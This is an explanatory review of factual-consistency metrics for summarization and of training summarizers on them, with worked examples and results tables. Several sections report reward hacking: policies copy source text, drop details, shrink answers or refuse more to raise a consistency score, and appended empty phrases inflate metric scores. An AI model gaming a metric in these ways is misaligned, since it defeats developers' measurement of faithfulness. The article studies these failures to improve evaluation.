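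The evidence also doesn't isolate preference learning as the cause. Imitation alone produced over 40% of the final gap in both runs. The researchers didn't train a second preference algorithm on the same pairs, so they can't separate the effect of DPO from that of its training data. The pairs were also general training data, whereas OpenAI's were human comparisons of summaries. A plausible but untested explanation is that preference training rewards correct and sensible answers to most requests, and a model that learns this too broadly gives the correct answer even when asked to report someone else's.

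Changing the pairs helps, whatever the original cause. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt them to prefer the faithful summary of an opposing document, then reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, close to the gap after imitation alone in the earlier run. Prompt instructions were less reliable. Telling models to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge or opinion, made most of them more faithful but five of the fifteen less so. Gemma-3 12B had often reported a false claim correctly and then added a separate warning. The instruction ruled out the warning, and the model's faithfulness on safety topics fell by 26 points.

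## How factual-consistency metrics work and where they fail

When labelers choose between two summaries, they weigh accuracy, coverage and style together. Other summarization researchers were meanwhile building factual-consistency metrics, programs that check only whether the source supports each statement in the summary. These programs compare the summary directly with the source, so they don't need a reference summary.

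### Misused and added material

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues defined a hallucination as any part of a summary that the source doesn't support, even if the rest of the summary is good. Paraphrases of the source and anything a reader could infer from it don't count. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse the source's material, from extrinsic ones, which add material the source doesn't contain, as Pu and colleagues later did too.

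One BBC article in the XSUM dataset is about Zac Goldsmith becoming the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A model's summary called his rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor. The article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he held it, so this is an intrinsic hallucination. Another model wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", and "Nigel" is an extrinsic hallucination because it isn't in the article. The reference summary dated the election to 2016, which is also extrinsic, though true.

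Three annotators marked the hallucinated words in summaries of 500 articles. A summary counts in the table below only if all three marked at least one word in common.

| Source of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
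| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Reference summary | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The references added material as often as the models did, because each XSUM reference is the article's own opening sentence, which was removed from the text to be summarized. But the references misrepresented the article's content less than half as often as any model did. The models' additions were also mostly wrong. Annotators checked the hallucinated summaries against outside sources and found that about nine in ten of the best model's were false.

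Because of this, metric designers usually count a summary's additions as errors even when they are true. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) calls a summary with correct background knowledge accurate but inconsistent, and justifies flagging it on the grounds that summarizers of the time were usually wrong when they added something. That justification is weaker for current models, which know far more. The terms have also shifted. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for content that conflicts with the training data or with reality, so rates of extrinsic hallucination from different papers may measure different things.

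### Asking questions about the summary

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, turned the check into a reading test. Their metric, QAGS, picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a network writes questions that have these phrases as answers. A second network answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. QAGS then measures how many words the two answers share and averages the result over about 20 questions. If $X$ is the source and $Y$ the summary, the score estimates

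$$\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim p(Q\mid Y)}\big[D\big(p(A\mid Q,X),\,p(A\mid Q,Y)\big)\big],$$

where $Q$ is a question prompted by the summary, $A$ is an answer and $D$ measures the similarity of the answers. For answers of $a$ and $b$ words with $c$ words in common, the similarity is $2c/(a+b)$.

In one example, a rugby report says that Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, but a model's summary credits Kevin Sinfield. The two texts give different answers to the question of who scored, so that question gets 0. The summary also says Ryan Hall was "sent to Leeds Rhino" for the first time, when he had been sent to the sin-bin. The source doesn't answer the question about this, so it also gets 0. Both texts answer "six matches" to a question about the team's run, which gets 1. The average is 0.33, and the failed questions show where the errors are. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive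 Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, describes these question-based methods as easier to interpret than entailment-based ones but says they require a lot of computation.

On 235 summaries of CNN/DM articles, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of correctness, compared with 0.30 for the best older metric. On XSUM its correlation was only 0.17, even though the researchers had restored each article's missing opening sentence. Maynez and colleagues built a similar metric for XSUM and found a correlation of 0.04 with faithfulness.

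In question-based metrics such as QAGS, the question generator may often build the summary's mistake into the question. One summary said that a coal mine in Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the summary and article both gave the answer "coal", so the nonsensical claim passed. These metrics can also miss an error because no question is about it. With five questions instead of 20, QAGS's correlation with human judgments on CNN/DM fell to 0.42. Later metrics of this kind include QAFactEval, which also compares answers, and QuestEval, which adds questions generated from the source and so also measures some coverage.

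### Entailment between sentences

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of predicting whether one text, the premise, entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. A source should entail a faithful summary, so NLI models can be used to check consistency without further training, but one off-the-shelf model correctly classified only 52% of summaries as consistent or inconsistent.

Laban and colleagues traced the failure to the length of the inputs. NLI models had been trained on pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole articles. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed its three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence.

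SummaC instead compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. For the same example, this gave the following entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

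The simple version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column, which is the best support that any document sentence gives to that column's summary sentence. These values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their average, 0.67, is the summary's score. Without the unsupported third sentence, the score would be 0.985.

A single outlier can determine a column's maximum, so a second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column. It counts how many values fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score for the sentence. With only five ranges, the counts for summary sentence 1 would be 2, 0, 1, 0, 1.

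The simple version has two drawbacks. It checks each summary sentence against one document sentence at a time, so it can reject a true statement that combines facts from several. It also averages the sentence values, so high values offset low ones. In the example above, adding a sentence copied from the document, with a value of 0.99, would raise the score from 0.67 to 0.75 even though the unsupported sentence remained.

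FactCC, which Kryściński and colleagues published in 2020, also treats consistency as entailment but trains on examples generated by rules. A rule might negate a sentence to make a false example or paraphrase it to make a true one. This produces a million labeled examples with little effort, but models make mistakes that no rule produces. In a test on 373 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence consistent with the source and one inconsistent, FactCC picked the consistent sentence 70.0% of the time, compared with 72.1% for QAGS and 64.1% for a plain NLI model.

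### Trained checkers and single claims

Later checkers learned from more varied or more realistic examples. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) describes AlignScore as a language model trained on many different tasks to judge whether one text agrees with another. It splits up the texts, scores the parts and combines the scores. MiniCheck learned from synthetic examples designed to be as complex as the errors large language models make. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that a small version of MiniCheck matched GPT-4, and that the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 35,000 examples generated with a far larger Llama model. These checkers take little compute to run, but they output a score without a reason, and a developer can't easily tell which features of the text produced it.

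Another family has a language model split the summary into single claims and then check each claim against the source. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) defines the score as

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{I}\big[\mathcal{V}(a_k,\mathcal{C})=\text{supported}\big].$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the claims, $\mathcal{C}$ is the source conversation, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the language model's verdict. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. Atomic content units reverse the direction of this check to measure coverage.

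The list of verdicts shows which claim failed, but the score depends on how finely the model splits the text. One false claim lowers the score to 0.5 in a summary with two claims and to 0.9 in a summary with ten. The score is the same whether the false claim is trivial or reverses the whole story. Some versions, such as the one Liu and colleagues used, check the claims against outside sources, so they measure truth instead of faithfulness.

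Developers can also ask a language model about the whole summary without splitting it. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) instructs GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote the shortest unsupported passage they can find and give a reason.

### "Scheduled for the wrong week"

A case from the appendix of OpenAI's 2020 paper shows how such methods handle a small error. A 20-year-old with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job. As a result, she got no shifts that week, and she asks how to make up for it with a boss who likes to be feared. Stiennon and colleagues print the labelers' scores, out of 7, for several summaries:

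| Summary | Accuracy | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poster's own TL;DR | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 6.7B feedback policy: not scheduled this week, how to redeem herself | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 6.7B supervised baseline: "scheduled for the wrong week" | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The post's title: "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?" | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The supervised baseline's summary says she was scheduled for the wrong week, but she wasn't scheduled at all. A hand application of QAGS might use two questions. "What did I forget to give my boss?" gets "my schedule" from both texts and scores 1. "What have I been scheduled for?" gets "the wrong week" from the summary, but the post has no answer. If the answering network marks it unanswerable for the post, that question scores 0 and the summary scores 0.5. If the network instead picks "this week" from the sentence saying she was not scheduled for it, the error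 earns partial credit because both answers contain "week". With one shared word between answers of two and three words, the similarity is $2/5 = 0.4$, and the summary scores 0.7.

SummaC would split the summary into two sentences. A good NLI model should give the sentence about the wrong week a low value, perhaps 0.05, because the post contradicts it. The other sentence, "What do I do?", makes no claim, but the post contains a similar question, so the model might give it 0.9. These values are invented, but averaging them shows how a closing question that adds no facts could raise a bad summary's score from 0.05 to 0.475.

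The title should score well on any of these metrics because it contains almost nothing that could be wrong. Labelers gave it full marks for accuracy but a lower overall score than the summary with the error. A consistency metric would rank the title higher. Both rankings are reasonable, because the title is more accurate, but readers of the other summary at least learn that the trouble is about a schedule.

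A summary can therefore score well on consistency easily by saying little or by copying the source. Wang and colleagues note that their formula gives its highest score when the summary is the entire source. Maynez and colleagues warn that a document always entails its own first sentence, so entailment scores need a second measure. The "smart copier" of 2019 would have scored very well on such metrics.

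### How researchers test the metrics

*GO FIGURE* (2020) set out five conditions for a good metric. Among other things, its score should track the actual level of factuality, it should work across subject areas and types of error, and it should agree with human judgments. Most tests have focused on agreement with human judgments, using summaries labeled by annotators.

Laban and colleagues combined six such collections into one benchmark. Four of them show how much the collections differ:

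| Dataset | Articles | Share labeled consistent | Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | CNN/DM | 90.6% | 0.70 |
| CoGenSumm | CNN/DM | 49.8% | 0.65 |
| FRANK | CNN/DM and XSUM | 33.2% | 0.53 |
| XSumFaith | XSUM | 10.2% | 0.80 |

In SummEval, three annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the benchmark counts a summary as consistent only if all three gave it a 5. FRANK's annotators sorted errors into seven types in three groups. Semantic frame errors misstate who did what, or when or where it happened. Discourse errors link statements wrongly, for example by using "he" for the wrong person. Content verifiability errors are statements that a reader can't check against the article. The mix-up between Moon and Sinfield is a semantic frame error, and "Nigel" is a content verifiability error.

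Raw accuracy is misleading on such data. A program that called every SummEval summary consistent would be right 90.6% of the time. Researchers therefore use balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BAcc} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that a metric accepts and the share of inconsistent summaries that it rejects. A metric that accepts every summary therefore scores 50%. SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4% over the six datasets in the SummaC benchmark, 5 points more than any earlier method.

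Suppose a metric correctly classifies 74.4% of consistent summaries and the same share of inconsistent ones. Among 1,000 summaries with SummEval's proportions, it would flag 70 of the 94 inconsistent ones but also 232 consistent ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. As summarizers improve and make fewer errors, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings.

### Agreement on summaries by newer models

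The summaries in those six datasets come from systems that predate today's large language models. So do most of those in AggreFact, which merges several older collections. Its successor, LLM-AggreFact, covers text by newer models in 11 datasets, not all of them summaries. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists these balanced accuracies:

| Checker | Average over 11 datasets | AggreFact's CNN/DM summaries |
|---|---|---|
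| MiniCheck, 7B | 77.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.0% | 61.8% |

A small trained checker matched a much larger general model on average, but all three did far worse on the CNN/DM news summaries. One likely reason is that models copy a lot from these articles, so their errors are few and subtle.

*FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries by ten newer models from eight families and found that hallucination detectors were right only about half the time. It selected hard cases by taking the articles on a public leaderboard whose summaries existing detectors disagreed about most, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary summaries.

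Stronger judges did much better on this material. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, GPT-4o 79.5% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 60.8%. These scores come from FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge examples of human annotations, so a judge without those examples would probably do worse.

*LLM-ReSum* (2026) compares metrics' rankings with human rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair. For factual consistency on SummEval, SummaC-Conv reached 0.65 and a majority vote of language models reached 0.84. Ignoring ties, two rankings agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs, so SummaC-Conv agreed with people on about 83% of pairs and the vote on about 92%. No conventional metric did well in every field, and those that performed best on news didn't carry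 over to specialized documents, which included government reports averaging 27,631 words.

Language models are therefore now the better judges of consistency, at least on short texts. It is harder to say how accurate they are on ordinary summaries by the newest models, because SummEval's summaries are old and FaithBench's are unusually difficult.

### Shallow cues and empty phrases

A metric can agree with people for the wrong reasons. Ramprasad and Wallace tested six metrics for this problem: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (another trained checker), and GPT-4o mini prompted to give a score.

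One study trained a small network to predict human labels from surface features only, such as word overlap. Summaries that the network confidently labeled correctly counted as easy, and those it confidently got wrong counted as hard. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries, and QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply. This suggests that the metrics rely on the same surface features, but errors in the human labels may also explain part of the drop. A summary with a wrong human label can end up in the hard group, and even a perfect metric would lose points on it.

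A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the summaries. People had corrected false summaries with minimal edits, and GPT-4 had rewritten the summaries in ways that should not affect their truth. A good metric's score should rise after a correction and stay the same after a rewrite. QuestEval's scores barely changed after corrections. Most of the other metrics scored a false summary higher when the researchers appended a random sentence from the source, often by as much as when the error was corrected. This is expected for SummaC because it averages scores. MiniCheck and UniEval also tended to give lower scores when a rewrite expressed the same fact with a "not".

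The researchers then looked for phrases common in high-scoring summaries and added them to other summaries. Appending the fragment "the document discusses" raised the scores of SummaC-Conv and the three trained checkers by 0.1 to 0.15 on average. Correcting an error raises scores by a similar amount, and using a much better summarizer often raises them less. In one example, chosen because the effect was large, the phrase raised MiniCheck's score for a claim about water's "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

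Ramprasad and Wallace point out that people present the metrics as usable on any document and summary, so these failures matter even if no real summary ends this way and the metrics had no chance to learn about such phrases. The failures matter more if a developer optimizes a metric, because optimization produces unusual text, such as the summaries ending in "pls halp" that no labeler had asked for.

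GPT-4o mini was the most robust of the six. It reliably scored corrected summaries higher, and the empty phrases hardly changed its scores. However, its own knowledge sometimes skewed its scores. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles that had been altered to support a false claim, along with two summaries, one repeating the false claim and the other stating the true fact that the article no longer supported. The model scored the true but unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2%.

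A 3% error rate is low, and GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. But the errors are in the same direction as those Zahraei and colleagues found in summarizers, which sometimes replace a source's false claim with what they learned in training. A judge that learned the same thing is least likely to detect the error in those cases.

### Disagreement in the labels

The human labels behind these tests have some of the same problems as OpenAI's comparisons. Whether a summary is factually supported is a narrower question than which summary is better, yet the crowdworkers who judged summaries for QAGS had a Krippendorff's alpha of just 0.51 on CNN/DM and 0.34 on XSUM. For FactCC, crowdworkers agreed so little that the researchers labeled the test data themselves. Laban and colleagues cite earlier work that needed as many as eight annotators per summary to reach high agreement, while most datasets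 have three.

Estimates of how many reference summaries are faithful also vary between studies. Zhang and colleagues' crowdworkers judged 37% of XSUM references faithful, whereas Maynez and colleagues' annotators left just 23% unmarked, even though a word counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked it. The samples and instructions differed, but the gap is large for what seems to be a factual question.

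Some of the disagreement comes from vague wording in the summaries, such as "having doubts" in the wedding-dress example. Professional linguists marked sentences in meeting summaries that were too ambiguous to judge for *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025). After two experts had reviewed each case, agreement on which sentences were ambiguous was about 0.73 (Cohen's kappa). *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) gives such sentences a separate label, and *FaithBench* labels hallucinations "questionable" if people may disagree about them and "benign" if people may not mind them.

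Other labels are simply wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to find suspicious items in fact-checking benchmarks, then confirmed by hand that 117 were mislabeled. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that human labels are often wrong about individual sentences. In its review of suspicious examples from four benchmarks, the annotator judged 61 of 78 sentences unfaithful. A sample chosen for being suspicious can't show how common such errors are, but wrong labels limit what any test can measure. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, a perfect metric would score only 90%, and a metric that shared the annotators' mistakes could score higher.

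### Two signals with different gaps

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) consider any single metric unreliable but expect a combination to catch more kinds of error. Reward models and consistency metrics also each catch some errors that the other misses, most clearly when a summary leaves out content.

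The two signals don't help each other much with padding, which can raise both scores, or with a false claim that the summarizer has silently corrected. The table combines the results above with the tests of OpenAI's reward models:

| Feature of the summary | Reward model trained on preferences | Factual-consistency metric |
|---|---|---|
| People's roles swapped | Usually detects it (97% of pairs for the 6.7B model) | Built to detect it, but can miss it if no question or claim isolates the error |
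| Small invented detail | Often misses it, because labelers overlook it or value coverage more | Built to detect it, but unreliable on subtle errors |
| Main point missing | Usually detects it, because labelers value coverage | Misses it, unless the metric also asks questions about the source |
| Sentences copied from the source | Depends on what labelers reward: copying in 2019, coverage in 2020 | Gives a high score |
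| Added request for advice that the writer didn't make | Detected in 74.5% of pairs by the 6.7B model, 34.3% by the 1.3B model | Can miss it, because a question makes no claim |
| Padding | Tends to favor longer summaries | Several metrics reward copied sentences or empty phrases |
| True background that the source lacks | May reward it as useful information | Counts it as an error |
| Source's false claim silently corrected | May reward it, if labelers find the correction more believable | Should detect it, but a language model used as judge may share the belief |

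## What happens when factual consistency is the reward

Labelers often miss invented details. Factual-consistency metrics are designed almost entirely to detect them, so a developer might train the policy on a metric's score instead of collecting human comparisons.

Before OpenAI's experiments, *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) had already used an entailment score as one of several rewards. Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so the researchers corrected for length. They also measured entailment against the reference summary, which can reward a model for repeating any fabrications in the reference.

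### An entailment model as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, ran the first large test that compared each summary with its source. They started from T5 models fine-tuned on reference summaries, the largest with 11 billion parameters. A separate 11-billion-parameter entailment model read the source and the finished summary and estimated the probability $P$ that the source entails the summary. For a whole summary, the reward was

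$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SL}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi^{\text{SL}}$ the supervised baseline. This is OpenAI's formula with an entailment score in place of the learned reward and a KL coefficient of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The ideal policy for it is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi^{\text{SL}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

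Roit and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, which give exponents of 4 and 9. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to write either of two summaries, whose entailment probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. The ideal policy is about 10 times as likely to write the first as the second with the stronger KL penalty, and about 200 times as likely with the weaker one.

The entailment term can't rise above zero, which it reaches when $P$ is 1. Adding another fact to a fully supported summary therefore can't raise the term, but can lower it sharply if the fact is wrong. Only the KL penalty pushes the policy to keep the main points.

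Most of the experiments used XSUM, whose reference summaries often contain facts missing from the articles. The researchers scored the generated summaries with the entailment model and with Q², a question-answering metric they had not used in training. For 100 articles, three people also answered yes-or-no questions about each summary.

| XSUM, 11B models | Entailment model (training target) | Q² (not a target) | Average length (tokens) | People: article supports everything | People: has the main idea | People: concise |
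|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 63.9% | 41.1 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Baseline trained only on references that passed the entailment model | 74.5% | 43.0 | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2% | 48.4 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7% | 54.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| Reference summaries | – | – | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

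With the weaker penalty, the pass rate rose by 31 points when measured by the entailment model and by 29 when measured by human judgment. The entailment model's pass rate was far too high, by about 37 points before training and 38 after, but almost all of the improvement it measured was real. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the entailment model's errors, the gap between the two pass rates would have widened much more.

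A majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the most faithful policy. The only error in 28 of those was a small added detail, such as a name, number or job title. One summary called a man named Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The entailment model had passed most of these summaries, so further training on its score would do little to remove such additions.

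### What the policy gave up

To see how summaries became consistent, the researchers followed the policy with the stronger penalty through training and examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict had changed. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. In 13, it had used a broader phrase, such as saying that two astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Leaving out a doubtful detail is often good judgment, but a policy can leave out any detail, whether or not it is doubtful.

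Weaker regularization made the summaries shorter and less similar to the references, with ROUGE-1 falling from 45.3 for the baseline to 41.8. The share of the summaries' words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%. But the policy copied few long passages, and a measure that roughly tracks the average length of copied stretches rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. The two versions also used different sampling temperatures, so the KL penalty doesn't account for the whole difference between them.

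People found the main idea more often in these shorter summaries, but the summaries may still have lost other information. The evaluation covered only the main idea, and XSUM summaries are one sentence long, so a summary could lose a useful secondary fact and still pass. Correcting a serious error could also restore a main idea that was garbled in the baseline summary.

Small models were less stable. With the same settings as the $\alpha = 0.2$ run, a 220-million-parameter model learned to write summaries half as long as the references, while the 770-million and 11-billion versions changed length only slightly.

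### Against policies trained on preferences

Roit and colleagues also trained on OpenAI's filtered TL;DR posts and compared their summaries with those OpenAI had published from its larger policy trained with human feedback.

| TL;DR | Entailment model | Q² | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised T5 baseline | 94.1% | 74.3 | 27.7 |
| T5 with entailment reward | 99.4% | 77.6 | 26.6 |
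| OpenAI's feedback policy | 94.6% | 74.2 | 37.1 |

Entailment scores favor the policy that was trained on them, so Q² is the fairer comparison. That policy leads by 3.4 points on Q², but it led by only 0.7 when both policies summarized CNN/DM articles without further training. The policies came from different language models, and OpenAI's wrote summaries 40% longer, with more statements that could fail a consistency check. Human raters did not compare the two sets of summaries. They might well have preferred the longer ones, given how much OpenAI's labelers valued coverage.

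These numbers are not evidence that preference training made OpenAI's summaries less consistent, but consistency scores mostly fell in later tests of other models. Ye and colleagues measured three models on TL;DR before and after preference training. AlignScore fell for all three, from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J, and from 91.4 to 90.2 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. FactCC fell for BART and Llama but rose for GPT-J. In these tests, training on human preferences improved consistency weakly and unevenly at best.

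### Training on agreement between metrics

Ye and colleagues turned metric scores into preference pairs instead of using them directly as a reward. In early trials, direct use was extremely compute-intensive, and the policy often lost the ability to summarize unless both it and the metric were large. For each pair, the model wrote two similar summaries of a source, and the researchers scored both with two metrics that need little compute, SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore. SBERTScore matches each summary sentence with the source sentence closest to it in meaning. They discarded pairs where the metrics disagreed on which summary was better and trained the model on the rest with DPO.

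Agreement between the metrics might help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each metric picks the more faithful summary 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 56.25% of pairs and both are wrong on 6.25%, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. They would disagree on the remaining 37.5% of pairs, while the actual filter removed 27% to 37%, depending on the model and dataset.

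But the two metrics' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Both give copied sentences high scores, for example. Requiring the metrics to agree removes only the errors unique to one of them, as with the ensembles of reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

The main evaluation metric was AlignScore, which was not used to choose the pairs, although it also relies on entailment and may share some of SummaC's errors. On TL;DR, the method raised AlignScore from 84.9 to 94.2 for BART and from 91.4 to 93.5 for Llama. On XSUM, BART rose from 61.9 to 86.6, a higher score than two of the three larger models reached after the same training. Scores on FactCC, which was also not used in training, rose for every model on both datasets.

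Compared with using both metrics and keeping every pair, the filter raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other five. Four of those five were the BART and GPT-J runs on TL;DR.

But the metric-trained models did worse on overall quality. GPT-4o mini compared summaries of 500 posts and chose theirs over those from preference-trained policies only 39% to 43% of the time, and over those from the supervised models 41% to 47% of the time. Its most common reasons concerned detail, some of which the metric-trained models had left out to avoid errors. A language model judge can have a length bias, but one would also expect this result from a reward that gives no credit for coverage.

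### Training against planted errors

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built preference pairs by using a reference summary as the preferred answer and a deliberately corrupted copy as the rejected one. To corrupt the copy, a language model replaced names and other specifics with false values, then rewrote one or more sentences to add unsupported information. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4o judged the results by splitting each summary into statements and checking each against the source.

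| Share of statements judged faithful | Original model | Trained on references | DPO on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

GPT-4o's score was not the training target, but the researchers used it to pick the best checkpoint of each run, so it isn't fully independent. The gains over ordinary training on references are small and disappear at 3B. Even the largest gain is uncertain, because in the appendix the 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04 and the two comparison models score 0.74 and 0.75.

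Subtle errors made better training data than gross ones. For the 0.5B model, combining false specifics with light rewriting gave a score of 0.77. With heavy rewriting, the score was 0.71, slightly below that from training on references alone. Lakara and colleagues suggest that when the rejected summary differs too much from the preferred one, the model learns the preferred summary's style instead of its accuracy. They also noticed that very short summaries score as faithful but aren't useful, so their main measure averages faithfulness and completeness. On that measure, the 0.5B model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

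### A consistency reward pushed too far

Roit's larger models never collapsed, perhaps because the KL penalty kept them close to a good summarizer. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) removed that protection. Their models answered questions from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of sentences in each answer that a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model judged the passages to support.

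Copying raises such a reward even if the model gets no better at writing. If copied sentences are supported at rate $s_c$, the model's own sentences at rate $s_a$, and a share $\rho$ of sentences is copied, then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

In one set of human-labeled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others were unsupported. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 20% to 80% raises the reward from 0.90 to 0.96, though the model's own sentences are as unreliable as before.

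A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model found this shortcut and others:

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length (words) | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Consistency reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

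This is another case of overoptimization, this time of a metric instead of a learned reward. The reward nearly reached its maximum as the answers lost much of their useful content. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying but more than doubled refusals, and the copying penalty made the model refuse most questions.

Pham and colleagues got better results with a reward that counts a sentence only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and it says something the question alone doesn't already establish. For the same Qwen model, the error rate in sentences it wrote rather than copied fell from 4.7% to 2.9% on average over five datasets, and the number of such sentences that were supported rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. A model not used in training judged the errors. In a separate check with a Llama model, people found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after.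 The new reward also has a gap, since it gives no credit for declining a question that the passages can't answer.

### Three summaries and several rules

Developers who want to use both preference and consistency need a rule for combining them. Suppose somebody posts:

"I have shared a flat with Sam for two years. We get on well. Sam lost his job in March, and I have paid his rent since then, $900 so far. How do I ask for it back without ruining the friendship?"

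A policy can write three summaries:

- **A, complete with one error:** "Flatmate lost his job, owes me $900 in rent and refuses to pay. How do I ask without ruining the friendship?"
- **B, accurate but thin:** "My flatmate owes me money."
- **C, copied opening:** "I have shared a flat with Sam for two years. We get on well."

Nothing in the post says that Sam refuses to pay. The scores below are invented but follow the patterns in earlier sections.

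| Summary | Preference reward $r$ | Consistency $c$ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Highest preference reward | A |
| Highest consistency | C |
| Highest $r + wc$ with $w = 1$ | A (1.55, against 1.15 and 0.19) |
| Highest $r + wc$ with $w = 4$ | B (4.00, against 3.20 and 3.16) |
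| Highest $r + wc$ with $w = 30$ | C (28.9, against 28.7 and 17.5) |
| Highest preference reward among summaries with $c \ge 0.9$ | B |
| Highest value of the lower of consistency and coverage | A (0.55, against 0.30 and 0.10) |

A weighted sum can produce any of the three winners. A wins when $w$ is below 2, B wins between 2 and 25, and C wins above 25. A middle weight may not give a balanced policy, because strong optimization can make the policy choose the highest-scoring option almost every time, even when its lead in the total is modest. The same happens with preferences alone.

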